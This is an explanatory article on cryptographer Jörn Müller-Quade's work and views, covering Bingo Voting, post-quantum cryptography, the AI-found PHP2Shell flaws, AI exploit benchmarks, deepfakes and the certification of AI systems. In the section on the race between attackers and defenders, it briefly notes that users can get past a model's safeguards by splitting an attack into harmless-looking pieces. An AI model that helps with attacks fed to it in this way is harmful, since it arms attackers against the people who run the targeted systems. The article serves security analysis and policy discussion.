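# Jörn Müller-Quade's German interviews and talks on AI risks and IT security

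## Who Müller-Quade is and where he speaks in public

Jörn Müller-Quade is a German cryptographer. Cryptography is the study of methods that keep data secret or protect it from tampering, even when an attacker can read and alter all network traffic. He holds the chair of cryptography and security at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and is spokesperson for the KASTEL Security Research Labs, an alliance of Karlsruhe institutes that work on IT security. Journalists ask him for comment when a serious software flaw becomes public. Since 2018 he has also led a working group in a national expert network on artificial intelligence. He approaches AI as a security researcher, considering how attackers could use AI systems or attack them.

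### Career

Müller-Quade studied computer science in Erlangen and Karlsruhe and took his doctorate in 1998 at the University of Karlsruhe, which later became part of KIT. His field was computer algebra, in which programs manipulate equations exactly, as symbols, instead of approximating them with decimals. According to KIT's profile of his research group, he then spent two years at the Imai Laboratory in Tokyo and from 2001 to 2003 led the Karlsruhe part of a federal project on quantum cryptography. Quantum cryptography sends keys as quantum states, often of single light particles, so that eavesdropping disturbs the signal and can be detected. From 2003 to 2008 he headed a junior research group on long-term secure cryptography, which is meant to protect messages even from an opponent who copies them in encrypted form today and waits decades for a machine that can read them.

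He took up the Karlsruhe chair in 2009 and a year later became a director of the FZI Research Center for Information Technology, an applied research institute in the same city. His group's election scheme, Bingo Voting, won the German IT Security Prize in 2008, and its method for protecting software against copying, Blurry Box, won in 2014. Oliver Winzenried, who runs Wibu-Systems and shared the 2014 prize, writes in KASTEL Security Research Labs' *Insight* (2025) that Blurry Box went into a successful product.

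Also in 2008, the Federal Constitutional Court heard him as an expert on voting machines. In March 2009, the court ruled against the machines that Germany had used in the 2005 federal election, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge.

### How Bingo Voting works

*Bingo Voting* (Bohli, Mueller-Quade and Roehrich, 2007) starts from two demands on electronic elections that seem incompatible. Voters should be able to verify the count, because otherwise someone could manipulate a machine and steal the election unnoticed. They should also be able to deny how they voted, because a vote buyer could use any receipt that proves their vote.

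The scheme allows for a strong attacker who may have rewritten the voting machine's software and may stand outside the polling station demanding to see every receipt. However, the attacker cannot see into the booth or tamper with the random number generator inside it. Röhrich's short technical note in German, also titled *Bingo Voting*, compares this generator to a lottery machine or a bingo cage, which is simple enough that undetected manipulation would be very difficult.

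Before election day, the authority draws one random number per eligible voter for each candidate. With 100 voters and three candidates, that makes 300 "dummy votes". It publishes each one as a commitment, which hides the contents until the authority reveals them and prevents it from changing them. The authority also proves that every candidate has the same number of dummy votes.

In the booth, the voter picks a candidate on the machine. The generator then produces a fresh number, displays it and passes it to the machine, which prints a receipt listing all the candidates with a number beside each. The fresh number is printed beside the chosen candidate, and each of the others gets one of that candidate's unused dummy numbers. The voter only has to check that the number on the display is the one next to her candidate. She can show the receipt to anybody afterwards, because an outsider sees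 three random numbers and can't tell which one is fresh.

When the polls close, the authority publishes the result and all the receipts, and opens the safes holding the unused dummies. Each vote for a candidate leaves one of that candidate's dummies unused, and so does each abstention, so the candidate's votes equal the unused dummies minus the number of abstainers. Suppose 90 of the 100 vote and 40 of them choose candidate A. The other 50 receipts each use one of A's 100 dummies, which leaves 50, and subtracting the 10 abstainers gives A's 40 votes.

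A manipulated machine that moved a vote from A to B would have to print the fresh number beside B and a dummy beside A, and an attentive voter would notice the mismatch. The authority still has to show that each receipt contains exactly one fresh number, without revealing which. For each receipt, it publishes a list of the commitments to the numbers, a second list with the same contents in new commitments and shuffled order, and a third list made from the second in the same way. It then opens the commitments in the third list. A random choice from outside determines whether the authority must disclose how the first list maps onto the second or how the second maps onto the third. Neither disclosure reveals the vote, but each has an even chance of exposing a falsified receipt. If every receipt gets its own random choice, the probability that ten falsified receipts all go undetected is 1 in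 1,024.

Röhrich's example of such a safe is the Pedersen commitment, in which g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. To commit to a message m, the authority picks a random number r and publishes c = hᵐ · gʳ. Since gʳ is completely random, so is c, and no amount of computing power will extract m from it. Anyone who could cheat by opening the same c both as m with r and as a different m′ with r′ could also compute the logarithm of h to the base g, as (r − r′)/(m′ − m). The scheme assumes that nobody can compute such "discrete logarithms" in large groups. So the commitments keep the vote secret unconditionally, while the honesty of the count depends on an unproven assumption. This suits someone who works on long-term security, because a ballot must stay secret for a lifetime, while the count needs protection for only some weeks.

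Röhrich concedes that preparing and guarding the dummy votes takes considerable effort. They must be guarded because a thief with the list could pick out the fresh number on every receipt. In *Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution in the Improved Bingo Voting* (2020), Giustolisi and Bruni examined a later version with ProVerif, a program that checks models of protocols for possible attacks. They found that some properties require more trust than the designers had stated. For example, the procedure for settling disputes works as promised only if the voting authority is honest, although it should expose a dishonest one. It is also far from clear that the judges would have accepted the need for a mathematician to follow the published proofs under the court's 2009 standard, even though voters need no training to compare two numbers.

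According to KIT's profile, guarding only against known attacks works only until somebody finds a new one. The group therefore writes down a model of reality, lists its assumptions, defines the security goal and proves that nobody can violate the goal within the model. If somebody still finds an attack, the model or an assumption was unrealistic, and the researchers revise it. Under this method, the findings of Giustolisi and Bruni are a normal step in the work.

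### KASTEL and the Plattform Lernende Systeme

In 2011, Müller-Quade initiated KASTEL as one of three national competence centres for IT security, with money from the federal research ministry. Its emblem is Castel del Monte, a medieval castle in Apulia where visitors get lost even after getting past the walls. Today the name covers joint research by KIT, the FZI and the Fraunhofer institute IOSB. KASTEL's core programme, Engineering Secure Systems, has been a permanent part of the Helmholtz Association, Germany's large organisation of national research centres, since 2021 according to KASTEL Security Research Labs, or since 2020 according to KIT.

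The programme develops general methods and applies them in laboratories for energy, mobility and production. According to KIT, its researchers showed a Helmholtz delegate on 2 October 2026 how an attacker with a directional antenna can feed false GPS signals to an electrical substation and take transformers offline. Another demonstration covered attacks on how self-driving vehicles recognise traffic lights. In a third, AI computations ran on a medical platform inside a sealed cryptographic enclave, so nobody could see the patients' data.

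Much of this applies the reasoning of Bingo Voting to larger systems. The Helmholtz Association's *Calculating the value of cybersecurity* describes how KIT's researchers profile an intelligent attacker, identify the conditions under which a system withstands him and then judge how plausible those conditions are. Proofs are harder to obtain for larger systems. Eric Bodden, a professor of secure software engineering in Paderborn, wrote in a guest message for KASTEL's 2025 brochure that experience forces us to regard any larger system as insecure, and that engineers should design for resilience against flaws they do not yet know.

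The Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems") is a German expert network on AI. The federal research ministry set it up in 2017, and acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, runs its office. Its members come from research, business and civil society. They advise and publish but have no regulatory power. Müller-Quade has headed its working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics. He also appears among the researchers on KIT's *Trustworthy Agentic Systems* theme, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

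### The 2026 lecture on quantum computers

On 18 September 2026, Müller-Quade spoke in Bremen at the meeting of the Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians. The title of his talk was a question about what quantum computers can do and how they threaten our encryption methods. KASTEL Security Research Labs' short summary, *Jörn Müller-Quade about quantum computers and cryptography*, contains no quotations. According to the summary, he explained why physicists take quantum mechanics to describe nature accurately, how the superposition of many states helps with certain very hard computations, and how new cryptographic methods can still be secure.

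The threat is to the methods that two computers with no prior contact use to agree on a key or check each other's signatures. Common methods rely on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Laurent Schmalen, a communications engineer at KIT, explains in KIT's *Neue Verschlüsselung schützt vor Quantenangriffen von morgen* (2025) that such factoring is extremely laborious for conventional computers but would not be for quantum computers.

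The reason is a discovery the mathematician Peter Shor made in 1994. For example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat with a period of four. Half the period is two, and 7² leaves the remainder 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold a great many powers in superposition and let them interfere, as waves do, so that a measurement is likely to give a result from which the period can be calculated. A common misunderstanding is that it tries every factor in parallel and reads off the right one.

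The same quantum computer would also compute discrete logarithms. Lecture slides from Hochschule Trier, a university of applied sciences, therefore list the widely used Diffie-Hellman key exchange as broken, while symmetric methods such as AES, in which both sides already share a key, would remain secure with longer keys. In Bingo Voting with Pedersen commitments, the owner of a quantum computer could forge a count but could not read a vote from a commitment.

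Encrypted data is at risk even before a large enough quantum computer exists, because an attacker can store traffic now and decrypt it later. Cryptographers use a rule of thumb from Michele Mosca. If the years for which data must stay secret plus the years needed to switch to new methods exceed the time until a code-breaking quantum computer arrives, it is already too late for some of the data. Gerling (2026), in *Web-Server mit quantensicherer Verschlüsselung betreiben*, quotes an August 2024 judgment by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) that such a machine is probably achievable within at most 16 years. The slides from Hochschule Trier put the BSI's expectation at the early 2030s, which is within that limit but leaves far less time. Medical records that must stay confidential for twenty years fail Mosca's test on either estimate. Müller-Quade's group has worked on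 one such case, how medical devices already in use can switch to quantum-resistant methods.

The main remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. One family of methods hides a secret list of numbers in a set of linear equations and adds a small random error to each result. School algebra would be enough to recover the secret if there were no errors, but the designers assume that the errors prevent even a quantum computer from doing so. Cryptographers state such assumptions openly and keep them under review. Schmalen's team instead uses quantum physics to distribute keys for symmetric encryption, and in March 2025 it protected a live video transmission over optical fibre in Munich this way. KASTEL Security Research Labs do not report which of the new methods Müller-Quade discussed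 in Bremen.

One has to go back to a KIT press release, *Roadmap zur Cybersicherheitsforschung* (2019), for his own words on the subject. He said that nobody had yet built a large enough quantum computer, but that this could change quickly, and that progress was such "that we must already take precautions today" (in translation). He wanted complex networked systems to move to future-proof encryption, which he said still needed research. His advice has held up well, as a May 2026 meeting at Fraunhofer AISEC, *From Early Warning Signs to the Workbench* (2026), already discussed finished standards, security chips and tools for the migration.

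### What survives of his public statements

The Bremen lecture is typical of the recent record. On 22 October 2026 Müller-Quade gave several interviews about a newly discovered vulnerability, a flaw that attackers can use, in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. KIT paraphrases his assessment and does not name the broadcasters or newspapers. A search for him at the regional broadcaster SWR, the national radio station Deutschlandfunk and Karlsruhe's daily Badische Neueste Nachrichten turns up no dated item, though media libraries delete many items and newspapers put others behind paywalls. In 2025 he discussed data protection on a Karlsruhe panel with Markus Beckedahl, the journalist who founded the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, but no statement of his from that evening has surfaced. On 9 October 2026 he and others signed the Karlsruhe Manifesto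 for Digital Sovereignty, and what he said at the ceremony exists only in KIT's paraphrase.

Most direct quotations from Müller-Quade are in written sources. KIT (2019) quotes him in a January press release on attacks that use AI. The Helmholtz Association's *How can IT systems be made more secure?* is a longer, undated conversation in English about everyday IT security. He answers questions about certifying AI in Plattform Lernende Systeme's written interview *3 Questions for Jörn Müller-Quade*. He signed the editorial of KASTEL's 2025 brochure with Christian Wressnegger and Mario Strefler, so its statements come from all three.

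He also explains things outside the media. In July 2025 the ZKM, Karlsruhe's centre for art and media, showed an installation he had built with his colleague Jeremias Mechler. Visitors turn a dial to slow down a running program until they can watch it work.

The written material went through press offices, and some of it through translators, so it is deliberate but more polished than live speech. Its age is a bigger problem for learning his views on AI. The January 2019 quotation predates ChatGPT by almost four years. His comments from autumn 2026, when AI systems could do far more, are available only in his institute's paraphrase.

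## AI-assisted attacks, deepfakes and the attacker's advantage

### PHP2Shell

The PHP vulnerability that Müller-Quade discussed in his interviews of 22 October 2026 was a pair of flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. When a visitor opens a page or submits a form, PHP code on the web server fetches the necessary data from a database and builds the page that goes back to the browser. Anyone who can run their own code on that server can usually read customer records, alter the website or install further malware.

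The two flaws let attackers do this without logging in. According to *KI findet PHP-Lücke, BSI rät zum Abschalten* (Cornelißen, 2026), they affected every PHP installation that handles web requests, back to at least PHP 5, released in 2004. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, updating WordPress or a shop system did not help. In the most exposed set-up, where PHP runs inside the Apache web server, the attack took effect before any of the website's own code had started. The technology news site heise reported that an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into a working attack, became reliable only after thousands or tens of thousands of requests, but a script can send that many overnight.

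Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found the flaws independently, both with AI. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz found them on 19 August with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and told the PHP developers five days later. Wiz also used the model to help with the exploit, and called such models "critical to making this process practical".

The developers planned to publish the details and the updates together on 22 October, so that attackers would have no head start. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared in forums with a wrong release date and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. The developers brought the release forward to 4 pm the next day. In the meantime, Calif accidentally published a video demonstrating an attack, and the software supplier Chainguard broke the embargo by distributing versions that already contained the fix. Cloudflare,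 which filters traffic for many websites, saw millions of attempted attacks, the first about ten hours before the details were public.

The BSI issued a warning at level three of four. It advised operators who could not install the patch immediately to consider taking their servers offline, since the known workarounds gave only partial protection. Many operators did so. The Charité, Berlin's university hospital, went completely offline, and the city's portal berlin.de went partly offline. The Berlin police's online station and the sites of authorities and police forces in Bavaria and Lower Saxony were unreachable. Governments in Denmark, Finland, France and the Netherlands also took pages down. ntv's *Was die PHP-Sicherheitslücke für das Internet bedeutet* (2026) warned that the danger was far from over despite the updates, and the Digital Ministry took the same view a day later, according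 to Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026).

According to KIT, Müller-Quade considered the vulnerability extremely critical. He judged that it gave attackers complete control of an affected web server and endangered online shops and other business-critical services in particular, as well as public bodies and universities. His assessment agrees with the severity score and the BSI's warning. His point about businesses was worth making because the prominent outages were mostly in the public sector. Companies may also run PHP without knowing it, since some firewalls, routers and network storage devices use it. KIT's summary does not mention AI, so his view of AI's role in the discovery is unknown.

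### One flaw is enough

PHP2Shell fits an old argument in IT security, that attack is easier than defence. The defender has to close every dangerous flaw on every machine while keeping the service running, whereas the attacker needs only one flaw on one machine, can choose the moment, and loses almost nothing if the first ten thousand requests fail. AI reduces the work each attempt takes, so targets that were once not worth a week of an expert's time become worth attacking. Flaws are plentiful because people have been writing software with mistakes in it for decades. KIT's summary of the October interviews does not include this argument, so the argument should not count as Müller-Quade's own.

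Suppose, for example, that a system has 20 flaws and the defender finds each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one flaw remains in about 64% of cases. If the defender finds each flaw with probability 0.99, at least one still remains in about 18% of cases. With 200 flaws, the same defender misses at least one in about 87% of cases, and would have to find each with probability 0.999 to reduce that to about 18%.

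The result depends heavily on assuming that the tool finds each flaw independently. If the defender's tool catches either all 20 flaws or none, each flaw still has a 95% chance of discovery, but the chance that any remains is only 5%. Real tools are somewhere in between, since a tool that can detect one kind of mistake tends to find many examples of it.

The example also counts every remaining flaw as a successful attack, but an attacker has to find the flaw and get past the system's other protections. If an attacker manages both for only half of the missed flaws, the 64% falls to about 40%. The attacker's chances are lowest when both sides search with the same tool, because the attacker then tends to miss the same flaws as the defender. PHP2Shell offers some support for this, since two teams using models from rival companies found the same two flaws.

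A third assumption, the fixed stock of 20 flaws, makes the defender's position look better than it is. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) points out that new releases, updated components and drifting configurations keep adding vulnerabilities. It therefore treats repair as a queue, which stays under control only if findings arrive more slowly, on average, than the team can handle them. A team that receives ten findings a week and fixes eight falls further behind every week, and a better search tool makes its backlog grow faster.

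The PHP developers are already close to this situation. Between July and the October release, they published 15 numbered vulnerabilities and also had to sort through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps them check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision and every patch.

After a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and attack systems that haven't been updated. The BSI warned during PHP2Shell that AI tools have made this analysis quick. In idw's press release *Rennen mit der Roten Königin* (2026), Christoph Landolt of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security cites a website that tracks the time from a flaw's disclosure to an attack. At one point it showed about 2.3 years for 2018 and about ten hours for 2026. Such averages depend a lot on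 which flaws are included, but even without an exact figure, it is clear that a monthly update routine is too slow.

### The case for the defenders

The same events support a more hopeful reading, because Wiz and Calif reported the flaws they found, which had been in PHP for some twenty years. In the newspaper commentary *Sicherheitslücke bei PHP*, Drosdowski (2026) argued that AI was not the problem and could protect people's data if used with care.

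Konrad Rieck, who works on machine learning and security at the Technical University of Berlin, had made the general case five months earlier at a press briefing. In the transcript, Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026), he says that the flaws AI finds are already in the software, and that each one found potentially leaves one fewer. Software makers can search their own code before release, which outsiders cannot do. Mozilla, for example, used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find about 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

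Rieck thought a model that can write exploits could also be somewhat useful to defenders, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real. Such proof would help the PHP developers with their hundred useless reports. He thought attackers had the advantage at that moment, though not a huge one. He advised defenders to get through the wave of newly found flaws, after which systems would probably be more secure.

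The made-up example favours him more than it first appears to, because a seemingly small rise in the detection rate, from 0.95 to 0.99, cuts the defender's failures from 64% to 18%. But only those who can pay for this improvement can have it. Thorsten Holz, a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, said at the briefing that large companies were already searching their software this way, while smaller ones might lack the skills and the money. Jonas Geiping, who studies AI safety in Tübingen, expected that companies might have to run the most expensive model on their own code for months to be ready when everyone else gets access to it.

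### From a crash to a working attack

Holz also had measurements of how well AI models exploit flaws, which is a separate skill from finding them. They came from a test he had built with researchers from Berkeley and Arizona State University. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took part. The test had a little over 900 tasks, most involving ordinary programs and some involving the Chrome browser or the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A human specialist can need days or weeks to write an exploit for Chrome or the kernel. In each task, the model received a program and an input that crashed it. With no human help, it then had to produce an exploit that ran code of the attacker's choosing.

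With the targets' protective mechanisms switched off, Claude Mythos Preview managed this in about 160 cases (roughly 18%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in about 120 (roughly 13%). Older models solved none. When the researchers switched the mechanisms on one after another, the models needed more time and succeeded less often, but they still sometimes succeeded.

The companies ran the tests on their own models, and Holz's team analysed the results without direct access to the models. This weakens the results but doesn't invalidate them, because the team had written the tasks. More seriously, the test measured only how well the models turn a known crash into an attack. It did not measure how well they find flaws from scratch or repair them, so it cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more. By August, Wiz was using a newer model both to find flaws and to exploit them, so the May percentages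 are a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

Holz observed that different models solved different tasks, with only partial overlap. This bears on the made-up example, because a defender who has searched with one model cannot rely on an attacker's model having the same blind spots, even if the coincidence in the PHP case might suggest otherwise. Rieck added that no model will ever find all possible vulnerabilities, which he said he can prove, but that one might find nearly all of those that occur in practice.

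### A model of the race

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study whether better AI helps the defender when both sides have it. The players are an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first and can release a new model to everybody at once, withhold it from everybody, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker.

Defender and attacker then race over one to three vulnerabilities in weekly rounds. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users take nine weeks to install it everywhere, in line with an industry average of about 63 days. The attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit or derive one from the published patch. Each step's weekly probability of success depends on the AI model used. Once the exploit works, the attacker can strike every week, and the damage is proportional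 to the share of machines that still lack the patch.

A step that succeeds with probability κ in any one week takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the times for successive steps add up. With the study's rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the attacker needs 1/0.07 + 1/0.04, or about 39 weeks, to get from nothing to a working exploit, and the defender needs about 35 weeks to ship a patch. With the rates for Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. Both sides become much faster, but the attacker goes from four weeks behind to three weeks ahead. These sums are for a single flaw and leave out the route through the published patch. The nine weeks for installation stay the same.

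This explains the study's main result, that the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker but gains little when both sides improve together. When both always have the same model, progress from GPT-4o to Mythos raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's expected loss falls only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 units. Landolt compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos while the attacker is still using its predecessor, the loss falls to 9.5 and the attack frequency to 0.26.

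The paper calculates that the best head start for defenders is about 24 weeks with two vulnerabilities and 12 weeks with one. Neither number should be adopted as it stands. The success rates are estimates from a panel of five "experts", all played by GPT-5.1 after reading test results, and the attacker's lead depends on them. The panel put the weekly chance of writing an exploit more than six times higher for Mythos than for GPT-4o, but the chance of successfully testing a patch only about three times higher. If AI speeds up testing more than the panel thought, the attacker's lead shrinks or disappears. The paper also assumes what each week of delay costs the AI company, using a value chosen from those at which a limited head start comes out best. When the panel's estimates were varied at random, some head start for defenders was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs, which is good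 support for giving them one.

A head start also lasts only until attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Holz expected in May that openly available models would catch up with the leading ones in six months to a year, and Geiping thought four to six months possible. A 24-week head start could therefore end before the company releases the model to everyone. Safeguards in a released model can only partly replace a head start because, as Geiping explained, users can split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and give them to the model one at a time.

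The PHP case shows another gap in the model. In the model, the defender can only work on the patch, whereas the Charité and many others disconnected their servers. That stopped attacks at once but left the service unavailable. The study also does not account for leaks by people who were supposed to be defending, as happened in October.

The paper's most practical finding, from its sensitivity analysis, is that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the outcome more than the speed of finding flaws. If users installed updates at a rate of about 45% of machines per week instead of 11%, attackers would gain nothing from reverse-engineering patches. Funding maintainers and automatic updates may therefore do more good than funding another tool for finding bugs.

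### Deepfakes and impersonation

Many attackers use social engineering, which means persuading a person to give them access instead of exploiting a software flaw. At the briefing, Holz gave typical examples such as an email that seems to come from the boss, a document supposedly sent by the office scanner, or a message from the personnel department about a change to a pay slip. AI can collect details about the victim and tailor the message. He expected attackers to imitate voices more often in future, for instance in calls from a supposed grandchild who needs money.

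A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person. No statement by Müller-Quade on deepfakes has turned up, but few of his interviews are available, so he may have discussed them elsewhere. Other researchers do the relevant work at his university, KIT. Jutta Jahnel of KIT's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis heads DEEP-PRISMA, a three-year project that began in February 2026 and studies how young people deal with abusive deepfakes.

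KIT (2026) notes in a press release on the project that criminals use deepfakes to get at passwords, bank accounts and trade secrets. Jahnel, however, cites studies according to which about 98% of deepfakes are pornographic and 99% of those show women or girls, but cautions that exact figures are hard to establish because so many cases go unreported. The fake itself harms these victims without anyone breaking into a computer, so a software patch would not have protected them.

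Rieck's team measured AI's effect on fraud by sending people phishing emails, which try to lure the recipient into clicking a link or giving away a password. Personalising the emails with AI nearly tripled the share of people who clicked. The researchers used freely available models on their own computers, so restricting access to the newest models would not prevent such attacks. Rieck pointed out that not everyone who clicks goes on to enter personal data.

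The arithmetic of the 20 flaws also applies to employees. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of clicking on a phishing link. The chance that at least one will click is then about 63%. If personalisation triples the individual chance to 3%, that figure rises to 95%. Training can lower the individual chance, and at KASTEL on 2 October Benjamin Berens demonstrated NoPhish, a set of four measures for making people aware of phishing and protecting them from it. With enough employees, though, somebody will eventually click. An organisation does better to limit the damage one deceived person can do, for example by requiring a second signature for large payments, or a call back to a known number when a caller who sounds like the boss asks for an urgent transfer.

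## When an AI system can be trusted: his case for selective certification

Testing an AI system cannot prevent every dangerous mistake, just as training staff against phishing cannot. In a written interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Müller-Quade says he wants independent bodies to examine the riskiest AI systems, and developers to put simpler safeguards around some of them. The English text shows no date, and neither does idw's *Vertrauenswürdige KI-Systeme*, a picture page for the German original, but a statement he made in November 2020 covers some of the same topics.

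### From black box to certificate

He begins by observing that even experts often cannot understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. The system is a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why one leads to the other. For example, a system learns to brake in response to camera images through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the results are good. No programmer writes the rule it follows, and reading the numbers explains very little. The problem has persisted since the interview. In *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), an article in the German Informatics Society's Das Informatik-Magazin, Aleksandra Sowa writes that even the best scientists often do not understand what happens inside a model, sometimes years after its launch.

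A customer therefore cannot judge whether the system is safe for a particular purpose. An independent body can run tests that the customer lacks the skill or time to run, and report the result in a certificate. Müller-Quade adds that certificates give conscientious manufacturers an advantage. If buyers can't tell which products were made carefully, they will tend to choose the cheaper one, and the manufacturer who paid for testing loses out. The economist George Akerlof described this effect in 1970, using the market for used cars as his example.

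But the examiners face the same black box, and Müller-Quade concedes that this makes certification much harder. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 situations, they would need about 30,000 test runs without a single failure, because a system that fails on average once in 10,000 situations would still pass all of them about 5% of the time. The result would also hold only for situations like those in the test, and an attacker looks for different ones. In an interview included in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, 2021), the Oldenburg safety researcher Werner Damm says that no reliable method exists for determining how often a learning system will make wrong decisions.

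A system that keeps learning may also behave differently a month after its examination. Müller-Quade concludes that a one-off certificate is not enough and that certification must become an open process. In acatech's *Certification of AI*, on 20 November 2020, he complained that existing schemes were often too slow and that some IT systems were not developed further because renewing the certificate would cost too much. Certification can then weaken security, since a manufacturer might put off a patch to keep its certificate. He wanted a certificate for AI that stays valid regardless of technical progress.

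The white paper acatech was announcing that day, *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, 2020), differs slightly. It recommends certifying a system before it goes on the market and recertifying it regularly if it keeps learning. Customers then know how the system behaved at its last examination, but the cost recurs each time. For a certificate to remain valid when the system changes, it would have to be based on a part of the product that stays the same.

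Because certification can be complex and slow, Müller-Quade would reserve it for systems of increased criticality, those whose particular use could cause serious harm. He says a wrong music suggestion is no drama and needs no certificate, but he sees more need in autonomous driving and medical technology. In a press release on medical AI, idw quotes him calling data the Achilles heel of such systems. According to the release, faulty or deliberately falsified training data can lead to wrong diagnoses. An examiner would therefore have to check where the data came from and how the finished program performs.

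### A simple guard around the AI

Müller-Quade says that, in some cases, developers will probably have to combine AI with well-understood protection mechanisms to cope with the black box. He gives no example, so the following one is only an illustration.

A trained system drives a car at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. A short conventional program can overrule it and follows a single rule: if the gap to a stationary obstacle shrinks to the stopping distance, brake fully, whatever the trained system wants. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed times the delay, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

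30 · 0.5 + 30² / (2 · 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

If the sensor and brakes work as assumed and the obstacle was not already closer than that, the car stops in time even if the trained system misreads every image. An examiner can check this without understanding the trained system, and the manufacturer could retrain the system every week without affecting the guarantee. Such a guarantee is close to the lasting certificate Müller-Quade asked for in 2020, though he does not make this connection himself.

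The conditions matter a great deal. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at about 62 km/h. A child who steps out 40 metres ahead is inside the stopping distance. The examiner can at least write these conditions down, as Müller-Quade's research group does with the assumptions behind a cryptographic proof. Where the conditions may not hold, the examiner can demand a larger gap or a lower speed.

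An attacker who deceives the sensor can defeat the rule without changing the program, which still behaves exactly as certified. Suppose he makes every distance look 30 metres longer than it is. The program brakes when the sensor shows 90 metres, but the obstacle is only 60 metres away. The car covers 15 metres before the brakes respond and has 45 left, so it hits the obstacle at √(30² − 2 · 6 · 45), or about 19 m/s (68 km/h).

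A second sensor of a different type helps if the program always uses the shorter of the two measured distances, because an attacker then has to deceive both sensors to hide an obstacle. But deceiving either one is enough to make the car brake hard on an empty motorway.

The distance rule also doesn't help at a red light when the junction is empty. At KASTEL on 2 October, Alessandro Erba demonstrated attacks on traffic-light recognition and covered countermeasures. KIT does not report how the attacks worked or how often they succeeded, so the demonstration is evidence that the threat deserves attention, but not of how large it is. If an attack made a red light look green, the road ahead could appear clear until another car crossed from the side. To detect such an attack, the guard would need its own source of information about the light. This could be a digitally signed radio message from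 the traffic signal, though the car would then depend on the signing key staying secret.

Many AI systems have no safe default comparable to braking. A diagnostic program can miss a tumour or send a healthy patient for treatment, and either error can cause harm. The cryptographic enclave that KASTEL showed on the same day keeps patients' data confidential but does not ensure that a diagnosis is correct. Detlef Houdeau of the chipmaker Infineon, another interviewee in the 2021 white paper by Heesen and colleagues, wants an emergency stop for every AI system. That is sensible, but it works only if somebody notices the malfunction in time.

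### Sorting systems by the harm they could do

In his interview, Müller-Quade gives examples at either end of the scale but no rule for the cases in between. The white papers supply a rule, but it is a joint position. He was one of three project leaders for the 2021 paper, which has 15 authors. In that paper, a system's criticality rises with the possible harm to people's lives and rights, and falls with people's freedom to avoid the system, adjust it or reverse its decisions. Both factors depend on how the system is used. Heesen and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which may be unproblematic until it sends data about the household to its manufacturer.

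In their 2020 paper, more critical AI systems face stronger state intervention. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also sorts systems largely by use, but treats several of the paper's examples differently.

| Example | Joint white paper, 2020 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No certificate | Minimal risk, no special duties |
| Allocation of university places | Certification by an independent body | High risk, supplier assesses itself |
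| Credit scoring by companies with great market power | Certification by a state body | High risk, supplier assesses itself |
| Self-driving cars on public roads | State approval, a step above certification | Left mainly to vehicle-approval law |
| Remote biometric identification | Possible ban or restriction | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions; otherwise mostly high risk |

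The main difference is that in the white paper only an examination by an independent third party counts as certification, whereas the Act lets suppliers of most listed high-risk systems assess themselves. The Act's rules for medical devices come closer to what Müller-Quade wanted, because they class AI in these devices as high-risk where the law on medical devices already requires an outside assessment.

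The Act keeps the four classes of the European Commission's 2021 proposal: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Its bans have applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether these duties already bind suppliers depends on what Parliament and the member states decided about the postponement. One reason for the proposed delay was that technical standards were not finished. In November 2020, Heesen and colleagues had already reported that hardly any recognised standard was specific enough to certify an AI system against.

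The views of Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a computer security researcher in Darmstadt, make Müller-Quade's music example look less safe. Sadeghi told Plattform Lernende Systeme that everyone recognises AI in medicine, finance and law as critical, but that the consequences of recommendation algorithms at Facebook, Twitter and Google are easy to overlook. He worries about echo chambers and their slow effect on democracies and elections.

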